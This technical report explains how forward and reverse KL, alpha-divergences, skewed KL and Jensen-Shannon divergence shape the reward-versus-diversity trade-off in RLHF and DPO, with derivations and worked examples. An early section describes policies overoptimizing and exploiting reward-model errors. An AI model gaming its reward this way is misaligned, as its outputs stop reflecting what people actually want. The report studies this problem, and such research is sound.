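# Alpha-Divergence and Skewed KL in Preference Optimization: Trading Reward Against Diversity

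## The two directions of KL divergence and the two places where a divergence enters training

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training that adjusts a model toward responses people prefer. Most methods also limit how far the model may move, either by holding it near its starting version or by pulling it toward a chosen target distribution. Both approaches need a divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they agree. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on the order of the two distributions. One order favours concentrating on a few good responses, while the other favours keeping every plausible response. To trade reward against diversity, researchers have proposed two families of divergences, the alpha-divergences and the skewed KL divergences. Each family has an adjustable parameter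 that moves between these two behaviours.

Here, the policy is the model being trained, the reference model is the frozen model it starts from, and the target is the distribution that training would ideally reach.

### Why training needs a constraint

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score. The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and it is least reliable on responses unlike those the annotators saw. A policy that maximises the score without restraint therefore exploits the reward model's errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists symptoms that include repeated text, switches of language, and mathematical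 reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in a synthetic setting, where a "gold" reward model stood in for the human annotators and the policy trained against a second model fitted to the gold model's labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then declined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar hump in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of quality. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from policy to reference, the win rates followed the curve

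R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and movement beyond that point makes the model worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still cites the inverted U as the known result for both kinds of method.

Training on a reward also reduces output diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that diversity keeps falling when the objective has no KL term, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. This trade-off is worthwhile when the starting model is already capable, but the penalty can hold back learning when the starting model is weak.

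The penalty's benefit against reward exploitation is less clear than its popularity suggests. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy moved from the reference. At a given KL distance, however, it raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. Lambert nonetheless describes a KL penalty to the reference as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, and notes that many alternatives have appeared in the literature but disappeared in the next generation of models.

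### The regularised objective and direct preference optimization

The standard link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the model gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

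With a fitted reward in hand, RLHF maximises expected reward minus beta times a divergence. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference, the usual form is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π || π₀),

where the expectation runs over the policy's own responses and beta sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the second term: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

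This objective has an exact solution, which serves as the target p:

p(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it requires summing over every possible response, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets around the obstacle by solving the formula for the reward instead:

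r(x, y) = β log( p(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z(x) term is identical in both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in the place of p then gives a loss that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ] ),

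averaged over the preference pairs. Its gradient raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round receive more weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### Forward and reverse KL

For a policy π and another distribution p, the two directions are

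reverse KL: KL(π || p) = the average of log(π/p) over samples from π,

forward KL: KL(p || π) = the average of log(p/π) over samples from p.

The two directions of KL divergence use samples from different distributions. Reverse KL uses samples from the policy, so it penalizes the policy for placing probability where p has little, but barely penalizes it for ignoring a region altogether, because the policy never samples there. Forward KL uses samples from p, so it heavily penalizes the policy for placing almost no probability where p has some.

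The textbook example fits a distribution with one peak to a target with two. The target is an equal mixture of two bell curves (Gaussians) with standard deviation 1, centred at −4 and 4. The model is a single bell curve whose centre and width can vary. The two natural candidates score as follows.

| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: centre 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
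| Narrow: centre 4, standard deviation 1 | 15.3 | 0.69 |

Minimizing forward KL gives the wide curve, which covers both peaks but is tallest at 0, where its density is about 700 times the target's. Minimizing reverse KL gives the narrow curve, which matches one peak and drops the other, yet has a reverse KL of only log 2. This is why reverse KL is called mode-seeking and forward KL is called mass-covering. For a language model, dropping a peak would mean losing a whole type of good answer, and spreading would mean producing poor answers between or beyond the good ones.

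This picture depends on the model being unable to fit both peaks. If the model can combine two bell curves, both divergences reach zero when it matches the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by repeating the exercise with a flexible categorical distribution, where either direction can recover a complicated target. Many papers omit the condition that the model can't fit both peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, says that current reinforcement-learning methods are susceptible to mode collapse because they use reverse KL.

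Language models sit somewhere between the two cases. They can hold many peaks at once, as pretrained models already do, but they cannot represent every target exactly. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, cite a proof that models generating text one token at a time cannot capture all the distributions that a reward can define. That proof does not show that a policy must choose between two good answers. Lambert also describes a case in which the usual intuition reverses. When a policy has one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task, forward KL training can pull probability away from the old peak to cover the new data, while reverse KL can shift the new peak and leave the old one alone.

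Limited capacity can still cause collapse under reverse KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example with five possible outputs, of which three are correct and earn a reward of 1. The reference gives the correct outputs probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As beta shrinks, the target approaches the reference restricted to correct outputs, with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A policy with full freedom would match this target and keep all three. But suppose the policy can only choose between two imperfect candidates. One keeps those proportions and errs 7% of the time. The other errs 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second gains 0.05 in reward and is about 0.78 further from the reference in KL, so it scores higher under the objective whenever beta is below roughly 0.064.

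### f-divergences and the density ratio

Both directions of KL belong to a larger class. Let u be the density ratio, the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference's (or the target's) probability of it. A ratio of 2 means that the policy produces the response twice as often as the other distribution does. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator. The corresponding f-divergence is

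D_f(π || π₀) = the average of f(u) over samples from π₀, where u = π/π₀.

Because f is convex and the density ratio u averages to 1 under π₀, the average of f(u) is at least f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. Setting f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, because the factor u turns an average over the reference into an average over the policy. Setting f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) adds a term for responses to which the second distribution gives zero probability. This term is infinite for reverse KL, so reverse KL is infinite if the policy ever produces a response that the target forbids, while forward KL can still be finite.

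### Penalty placement and matching placement

A divergence can enter preference training in two places. In the penalty placement, it holds the policy near the reference while the training maximises reward:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β D_f(π || π₀).

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalised DPO in this way, hoping that other divergences would preserve more diversity than reverse KL. Here a new divergence changes the ideal solution, even for a policy of unlimited capacity with perfect training. As GX-Chen and colleagues show, a forward KL penalty replaces the exponential formula for the target with

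p(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Consider two responses with equal reference probability, rewards of 1 and 0, and beta = 0.25. The ideal policy under reverse KL gives the better response 98% of the probability. Under forward KL it gives 89%.

The label "mass-covering" describes what happens when a policy fits a fixed distribution, so it does not directly apply to the second result. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary rewards, the gradient of the forward-KL-penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target. They also find that, under either penalty, the ideal policy can have one peak or several, depending on beta, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

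In the matching placement, the developer first fixes a target p and then uses the divergence as the loss that pulls the policy toward it:

minimise D_f(π || p).

Go and colleagues train the policy toward a target distribution p. One of their targets is the pretrained model restricted to texts that satisfy a rule, such as containing no curse words, and another is the reward-tilted target of RLHF. If the policy can represent p, then forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence all reach their minimum at p. The choice of divergence still matters in practice because a policy of limited capacity can only approximate p, and each divergence ranks the approximations differently. Training data are also finite, and forward KL requires averages over a target that developers usually cannot sample from directly. Finally, gradient descent may find a good solution more easily under one loss than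 under another.

Reverse KL has a special property that makes the two placements easy to confuse. Writing out the reverse KL from the policy to the reward-tilted target gives

KL(π || p) = KL(π || π₀) − E[ r(x, y) ] / β + log Z(x) = log Z(x) − J(π) / β.

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward J is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to p. Dymetman stresses that this also holds for policies with limited capacity, because the identity is true of every policy, not just the best one. An RLHF run with the usual penalty can therefore be described either as maximising reward with a reverse KL penalty to the reference or as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted target p.

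### Why DPO has two descriptions

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from a reverse KL constraint, while Ji and colleagues state that DPO minimises forward KL. Both claims can be true because they concern different pairs of distributions.

The penalty uses reverse KL between the policy and the reference. This determines the formula for the target policy and, through it, the log ratios in the DPO loss. Forward KL, from the target to the policy, describes how DPO fits the policy. DPO learns by maximum likelihood on recorded preferences, and maximum likelihood, like forward KL, averages over data the policy did not generate. Ji and colleagues prove the correspondence for a generalised DPO loss with reward-based labels, in the limit of many sampled responses per prompt. Ordinary RLHF has the same target but approaches it by reverse KL, so the two methods can produce different policies when neither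 can reach the target.

"Replacing the KL in DPO" can therefore mean two things. Wang and colleagues change the penalty, which changes the target policy. Ji and colleagues keep the same target but fit the model to it with reverse KL instead of forward KL, a method they call efficient exact optimization (EXO).

### The convention for alpha

The alpha-divergences connect the two directions of KL through a single parameter, alpha. This report uses alpha = 0 for reverse KL, which takes the policy as its first argument, and alpha = 1 for forward KL, as Wang and colleagues do. Other researchers reverse the scale, including Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), whose analysis Dymetman discusses and whose divergence approaches reverse KL as alpha approaches 1. This report converts values from such papers and gives the original in brackets at first mention. Alpha selects the divergence, and a separate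 parameter, beta, sets how strongly the penalty counts against reward.

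## The alpha-divergence family

An alpha-divergence is an f-divergence whose generator is a power of the density ratio u, plus two correction terms that keep it from going negative. For any alpha other than 0 and 1, the generator is

f(u) = ( u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α ) / ( α(α−1) ),

and its derivative is

f'(u) = ( 1 − u^(−α) ) / α.

Wang and colleagues use this form in f-DPO, their generalised version of DPO. The second derivative of f is u^(−1−α), which is positive for every positive u, so f is convex for every alpha. Both f and f' equal zero at u = 1, where the two distributions give a response the same probability.

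Let p be the second distribution, which is the reference in the penalty placement and the target in the matching placement. Averaging f(u) over p gives

D_α(π || p) = ( 1 − Σ p(y)^α π(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1−α) ).

For alpha strictly between 0 and 1, the sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no response in common. The divergence therefore never exceeds 1/(α(1−α)), which is 4 at alpha = 0.5, whereas KL divergence can be infinite in either direction.

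### The endpoints and the midpoint

At alpha = 0 and alpha = 1 the generator becomes 0/0, so its value there has to come from a limit. L'Hôpital's rule replaces the numerator and denominator by their derivatives with respect to alpha, which are

−u^(1−α) log u + u − 1 and 2α − 1.

Setting alpha to each endpoint then gives

alpha → 0: f(u) = u log u − u + 1,

alpha → 1: f(u) = −log u + u − 1.

Since u averages to 1 under p, the u − 1 terms average to zero, leaving reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1. Wang and colleagues list the endpoint generators without these terms. Omitting them is harmless because, as Cichocki and Amari (2010) point out in *Families of Alpha- Beta- and Gamma- Divergences*, adding a multiple of u − 1 to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged. The added term shifts f' by a constant, which cancels in DPO because DPO depends only on reward differences.

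At alpha = 0.5 the generator simplifies to 2(√u − 1)², so

D_0.5(π || p) = 2 Σ ( √π(y) − √p(y) )².

At alpha = ½, the alpha-divergence is twice the squared Hellinger distance, or four times it if that distance is defined with a factor of ½. Swapping the two distributions turns alpha into 1 − alpha, so only the member at alpha = ½ is symmetric. Jensen-Shannon divergence is also symmetric, but it is not an alpha-divergence.

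Alpha matters little when the two distributions nearly agree. The second derivative of f at u = 1 is 1 for every alpha, so every divergence in the family is then close to half the average of (u − 1)². Wang (2025), whose method *APO* changes alpha during training, concludes that alpha mainly affects the path of training while the policy is still far from its target.

When the policy is far from the target p, a response that the policy drops completely adds p(y)/(1−α) to the divergence, and a response that the policy produces but p gives zero probability adds π(y)/α. At alpha = 0.1, a dropped response adds 1.1 times its target probability, while one with zero target probability adds 10 times its policy probability. At alpha = 0.9 the two multipliers are swapped, and at 0.5 both are 2.

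The resulting behaviour need not change evenly with alpha. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, a study of approximate Bayesian inference, solves a small example exactly. The target distribution over pairs of binary symbols gives 00 probability 1/4 and 11 probability 3/4. The approximation must choose each symbol independently, so it can produce both pairs only if it sometimes produces 01 or 10 as well. For every alpha up to 0.5, the best approximation produces only 11. Above 0.5, Minka's solution also produces 00, along with some mismatched pairs.

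| Alpha | Chance of a 0 in each position | Share of mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 38% |

In this case, the best approximation stays the same over half the range of alpha. The value at which it starts to change depends on the target and on what the approximation can represent, so 0.5 is not a general threshold.

Alpha can also lie outside the interval from 0 to 1. At −1 and 2, the family gives the two chi-squared divergences, each with a factor of ½, which divide the squared difference between the distributions by p and π respectively. At alpha of 0 or below, the divergence is infinite if the policy can produce anything that has zero probability under the target. At 1 or above, it is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the target can produce. Minka found that large negative values make a single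 bell curve fit only the peak with the most mass, while large positive values make it cover the whole target. Wang restricts alpha to the interval from 0 to 1 in preference optimization, arguing that values outside it make training harder to interpret.

### Origins in statistics

The alpha-divergence family is much older than language models. Cichocki and Amari trace it to Herman Chernoff and place it within the f-divergences, which Imre Csiszár and Tetsuzo Morimoto defined independently. Shun-ichi Amari developed the alpha-divergences further in information geometry, which studies families of distributions as curved spaces.

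Statisticians reached the same formula through tests of whether observed counts fit a model. Cressie and Read (1984), in *Multinomial goodness-of-fit tests*, combined the standard tests into one "power-divergence" family with a parameter λ. With the observed frequencies as the target and the model as the policy, alpha = λ + 1. Marriott, Sabolová and colleagues list the special cases in *The Information Geometry of Sparse Goodness-of-Fit Testing*. Pearson's chi-squared test has λ = 1 (alpha = 2), and the likelihood-ratio test has λ = 0, which is forward KL. Read and Cressie recommended λ = 2/3 as a robust choice, but the corresponding alpha of 5/3 is outside the range that preference-optimization researchers use.

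Conventions for alpha have long been inconsistent. Amari's parameter puts the two KL divergences at −1 and 1, but its sign varies between writers. Forward KL is at 1 in the table by Marriott and colleagues but at −1 under Cichocki and Amari's conversion.

### How alpha reweights samples

When a policy is fitted to a target, alpha acts through the gradient. For any f-divergence, the gradient is the average of f'(u) ∇log π(y) over the policy's own samples, where ∇log π(y) is the direction that raises the probability of response y. Inserting the alpha-divergence's derivative gives

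∇D_α(π || p) = −(1/α) × the average of ( p(y)/π(y) )^α ∇log π(y) over samples from π.

The constant part of f' drops out because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of each sample with weight (target/policy)^alpha. Wang proves this formula for APO. Following Minka's earlier derivation, each step can also be read as 1/alpha times a forward KL step toward the blend p^α π^(1−α), with the blend fixed during the step. The blend equals the target at alpha = 1 and moves toward the current policy as alpha falls.

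Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The policy produces A too often, B at the right rate and C too rarely.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Target probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weight at alpha = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Weight at alpha = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight at alpha = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log of target/policy | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

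At alpha = 1, a sample of C counts 16 times as much as a sample of A. At alpha = 0.5 it counts four times as much. At alpha = 0 all the weights are equal, which might suggest that reverse KL ignores the target. Equal weights on their own would indeed produce no update, since ∇log π averages to zero. But the factor 1/alpha grows without limit as the weights converge, and the product has a finite limit. For small alpha,

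(p/π)^α ≈ 1 + α log(p/π).

The 1 contributes nothing to the average, and the factor 1/alpha cancels the alpha in front of the logarithm. The effective weight under reverse KL is therefore the log ratio in the last row of the table. At alpha = 0.01, subtracting 1 from the weights and dividing by alpha gives −1.38, 0 and 1.40, already close to these log ratios.

In the simplest case, each response has its own logit, an adjustable score that the model converts into a probability. One gradient step then changes each logit in proportion to the product of 1/alpha, the policy's probability of the response, and the gap between the response's weight and the average weight.

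| Change in logit, per unit of step size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha = 1 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| alpha = 0.5 | −0.32 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| alpha = 0 (the limit) | −0.39 | +0.21 | +0.18 |

All three settings lower A and raise C. Forward KL raises only C. Reverse KL raises B slightly more than C, even though the policy already produces B at the right rate, because the policy seldom samples C and the logarithm reduces the effect of C's high ratio. The table shows the direction of one step, not the final result. The large weights near alpha = 1 also make the gradient noisier when training uses few samples.

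The limit at 0 is different if the target gives some responses zero probability. The expansion above does not apply to these responses because their log ratio is minus infinity. Their weight is 0 at every positive alpha, while the weights of other responses approach 1 as alpha approaches 0. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* with alpha-DPG, a method that fits a policy to the base model's correct answers. They show that, close to the reverse KL end, the update approaches REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement-learning rule that raises each sample's probability in proportion to its reward, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In this limit, the update does not depend on how the target divides its probability among the correct answers.

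### Three policies ranked by different divergences

Kruszewski and colleagues show in an appendix how alpha can change which policy is closest to a target. In their example, the base model chooses among three outcomes with probabilities 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. A verifier, a program that checks answers, accepts the first and third outcomes and rejects the second, so the target is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The three candidates are an even policy identical to the base model, a tilted policy that favours one valid outcome, and a peaked policy that almost always produces the other.

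The table gives each policy's divergence from the target, with alpha converted to the scale used here (one minus the value in the appendix).

| Policy | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | infinite | 34.07 | 3.47 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Tilted (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | infinite | 10.32 | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Peaked (0.01, 0.1, 0.89) | infinite | 10.58 | 1.61 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.67 |

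For the peaked policy, the appendix prints 1.78 at alpha = 0.1 and 1.18 at alpha = 0.3, but the formula gives 1.61 and 1.04. The two entries here use the corrected values, which do not change the rankings.

Near forward KL, the even policy is closest to the target, although 34% of its outputs are invalid. Below an alpha of about 0.71, the tilted policy is closest because only 10% of its outputs are invalid. Below about 0.36, the peaked policy is also closer to the target than the even policy. At an alpha of 0, all three divergences are infinite, so reverse KL cannot rank the policies.

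Kruszewski and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the divergence in two. Let m be the share of the policy's probability on valid outcomes, and let π_A be the policy restricted to those outcomes and rescaled to sum to one. Then, for alpha between 0 and 1,

D_α(π || p) = ( 1 − m^(1−α) ) / ( α(1−α) ) + m^(1−α) D_α(π_A || p).

The first term is a penalty for invalid outputs, and the second measures how badly the policy balances the valid ones. The even policy balances them perfectly, so all of its divergence comes from the first term. For the tilted policy at alpha = 1, invalid outputs account for 0.11 of the divergence and imbalance for 0.46. At alpha = 0.1, the figures are 1.01 and 0.32. As alpha approaches 0, the first term grows roughly as (1 − m)/α while the second stays finite, so for small enough alpha the policy with the fewest invalid outputs has the lowest divergence. Balance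 then affects the ranking only among policies with equal accuracy, such as the tilted and peaked ones.

The example compares three fixed candidates, so it shows what each divergence prefers when the target itself is out of reach.

### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence also has a parameter that writers often call alpha, and it contains the same sum of powers. With the target as its first argument, the definition that van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give becomes

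R_α(p || π) = log( Σ p(y)^α π(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

At order 1, the Rényi divergence is forward KL, as in the alpha family. At order 0, it is −log of the total probability the policy gives to responses that have nonzero probability under the target, whereas the alpha family gives reverse KL. This value is zero if the policy and the target give nonzero probability to the same responses, even if the probabilities differ greatly.

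In the three-outcome example, the even policy's target is the policy itself restricted to valid outcomes. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence has the same value at every order in such cases. Here that value is −log 0.66, or 0.42, while the alpha-divergence rises from 0.42 to 34.07 as alpha falls from 1 to 0.01.

Rényi divergence and the alpha-divergence still rank policies identically on a single prompt at any fixed order strictly between 0 and 1. This is because Rényi divergence is an increasing function of the Hellinger divergence of the same order (*A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, 2018), which is alpha times the alpha-divergence. The rankings can differ when training averages over many prompts, because the logarithm in Rényi divergence gives extra weight to prompts where the policy and target barely overlap. Cichocki and Amari use the similar name "Alpha-Rényi"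 for a divergence with a different scale factor, which, unlike Rényi divergence, recovers both KLs at its endpoints.

### Converting between papers

Four methods use alpha-divergences, with three combinations of scale and terminology. f-DPO compares the policy with the reference. The other three compare the policy with a target, though not always in its raw form. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method for learning from preference data, uses beta to rescale the policy and target before comparing them. APO compares distributions over a small set of sampled responses.

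| Method and source | Paper's alpha for KL with the policy first | Paper's alpha for KL with the policy second | Paper's name for KL with the policy first | Conversion to the scale used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, Wang and colleagues | 0 | 1 | reverse | none |
| f-PO, Han and colleagues | 0 | 1 | forward | keep alpha, swap the names |
| alpha-DPG, Kruszewski and colleagues | 1 | 0 | reverse | 1 minus the paper's alpha |
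| APO, Wang | 0 | 1 | reverse | none |

An alpha-DPG model labelled 0.9 has alpha = 0.1 on the scale used here, which is near reverse KL, while an APO run labelled 0.9 is near forward KL. APO's formula lists the target before the policy, but its limits match this scale.

In the f-PO paper, Han and colleagues describe DPO as minimising reverse KL and EXO as minimising forward KL. Ji and colleagues use the opposite labels, but the difference is only in terminology. Han and colleagues note that they order the distributions differently from other researchers, and their "reverse KL" averages over the target.

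## Skewed KL and the position of Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence can become infinite in either direction. An alpha-divergence with alpha strictly between 0 and 1 avoids this. So does skewed KL divergence, which keeps the KL formula but replaces the second distribution with a mixture that contains some of the first. Jensen-Shannon divergence is a weighted sum of two skewed KLs, so the same calculation can place both skewed KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence on the alpha scale.

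### How mixing limits the cost

Let π be the policy, p the reference or target, and s a mixing weight between 0 and 1. The two skewed divergences are

skewed forward KL: KL( p || s p + (1 − s) π ),

skewed reverse KL: KL( π || s π + (1 − s) p ).

Setting s = 0 gives the ordinary KLs. At s = 1, each formula compares a distribution with itself, so it is always zero. *DISTILLM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) traces the definition to Lee (2001).

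The mixture in skewed forward KL gives each response at least s times its probability under p. The ratio of p to the mixture therefore never exceeds 1/s, and the divergence, which averages the logarithm of that ratio, never exceeds log(1/s), or about 2.3 at s = 0.1. A response to which the policy gives zero probability contributes p(y) log(1/s) instead of infinity. The same argument with the distributions swapped shows that skewed reverse KL limits the penalty for a response that has zero probability under p.

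The earlier two-peaked target, with its wide curve over both peaks and its narrow curve on one, shows how much the ceiling changes.

| Skewed forward KL | Wide curve | Narrow curve |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 (ordinary forward KL) | 0.72 | 15.3 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| s = 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

A skew of 0.1 removes most of the narrow curve's disadvantage. At 0.3, the narrow curve has the lower divergence even though it misses half of the target. This comparison uses two fixed curves rather than the best fit at each s, but it shows that skewed forward KL is reliably mass-covering only when s is small.

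### Generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence

Generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with the same mixture m. With weight w on the policy,

JS_w = w KL(π || m) + (1 − w) KL(p || m), where m = w π + (1 − w) p.

Ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence has w = 0.5. The first term contains a skewed reverse KL with s = w, and the second contains a skewed forward KL with s = 1 − w. The two skews add up to 1, so they cannot both be small. At w = 0.1, for example, the forward skew is 0.9. Ko and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a single skewed KL. Both parts are bounded, so the full divergence is too, and at w = 0.5 it cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69).

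Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this divergence connects the two KLs. As w approaches 0, the mixture approaches p, so KL(π || m) approaches reverse KL. The other part, KL(p || m), compares p with a distribution that differs from it by an amount proportional to w. A KL between two nearly equal distributions grows with the square of their difference, so this part shrinks like w². Dividing everything by w leaves

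JS_w / w → KL(π || p) as w → 0,

and, by symmetry,

JS_w / (1 − w) → KL(p || π) as w → 1.

Huszár puts the weight on the data instead of the model, so his weight equals 1 − w. (His printed formula for the reverse KL limit divides by the larger weight but should divide by the smaller.) He illustrated the result by fitting a single round Gaussian to data it could not match. At w = 0.9 the fit resembled maximum likelihood, which minimises forward KL, and at w = 0.01 it was mode-seeking. He also observed that ordinary Jensen-Shannon behaved more like reverse KL than forward KL.

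The division matters because JS_w goes to zero as w approaches 0 or 1. Near the reference, its strength is proportional to w(1 − w), so lowering w from 0.5 to 0.1 at a fixed beta also makes the penalty about 2.8 times weaker there. A comparison of different values of w at one beta therefore varies the penalty's strength as well as its shape.

### Positions on the alpha scale near the reference

None of these divergences belongs to the alpha family, but each resembles one of its members when the policy and p nearly agree. If the generator f is adjusted so that f'(1) = 0, which leaves the divergence unchanged, then near u = 1

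f(u) ≈ f''(1) [ (u − 1)²/2 + (f'''(1)/f''(1)) (u − 1)³/6 ].

The factor f''(1) sets the overall strength of the penalty, which beta can absorb. The ratio f'''(1)/f''(1) determines how heavily the divergence penalizes producing a response too often compared with too rarely. For the alpha family, f''(u) = u^(−1−α), so the ratio is −(1 + α). Setting another divergence's ratio equal to −(1 + α) and solving for α gives its local alpha.

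| Divergence | f''(u) | f'''(1)/f''(1) | Local alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-divergence | u^(−1−α) | −(1 + α) | α |
| Generalised Jensen-Shannon | w(1−w) / [ u(wu + 1 − w) ] | −(1 + w) | w |
| Skewed forward KL | (1−s)² / [ s + (1−s)u ]² | −2(1 − s) | 1 − 2s |
| Skewed reverse KL | (1−s)² / [ u(su + 1 − s)² ] | −(1 + 2s) | 2s |

Ordinary Jensen-Shannon is therefore at 0.5, alongside the squared Hellinger distance. The two agree closely for small changes. After rescaling Jensen-Shannon so that f''(1) = 1, both generators give 0.0182 at u = 1.2 and 0.0223 at u = 0.8.

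The skewed KLs cover a wide range of local alpha, depending on s. At s around 0.1, skewed forward KL has a local alpha of about 0.8 and skewed reverse KL about 0.2, still near the KLs they came from. At s = 0.5, skewed forward KL has a local alpha of 0, the same as reverse KL, and skewed reverse KL has a local alpha of 1, the same as forward KL. Ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of these two skewed KLs. As s approaches 1, the rescaled divergences approach the chi-squared members of the alpha family, at −1 and 2 respectively.

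### Where the match with alpha fails

The local match uses only the shape of f at u = 1. Far from that point, Jensen-Shannon no longer follows the alpha-divergence at 0.5. A convenient generator for it, which gives twice the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence, is

f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log( (u + 1)/2 ), with f'(u) = log( 2u/(1 + u) ).

Jensen-Shannon resembles reverse KL when u is small and forward KL when u is large. When u is close to 0, f' is approximately log u + log 2, so it falls without limit but only logarithmically, as under reverse KL. When u is large, f' levels off at log 2. It also levels off under forward KL, but keeps rising under reverse KL.

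The next table shows twice this f' so that every column has the same slope at u = 1. Its last column gives the alpha whose f' equals Jensen-Shannon's at that density ratio.

| Density ratio u | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Alpha = 0.5 | Forward KL | Matching alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | −17.0 | −198 | −9,999 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −7.8 | −18 | −99 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −3.4 | −4.3 | −9 | 0.32 |
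| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The matching alpha falls toward 0 for responses that the policy has nearly stopped producing and rises toward about 0.72 for those it produces far too often, so no single alpha matches Jensen-Shannon once the policy has moved. Jensen-Shannon reacts weakly when the policy stops producing a response, which is consistent with Huszár's observation that it behaves more like reverse KL when the model cannot fit the data.

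Large ratios are common when u is computed over a whole response. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the reference does, the response has a ratio of about 17,000. The local conversion is therefore more useful for individual tokens, or early in training, than for long responses from a policy that has changed a lot.

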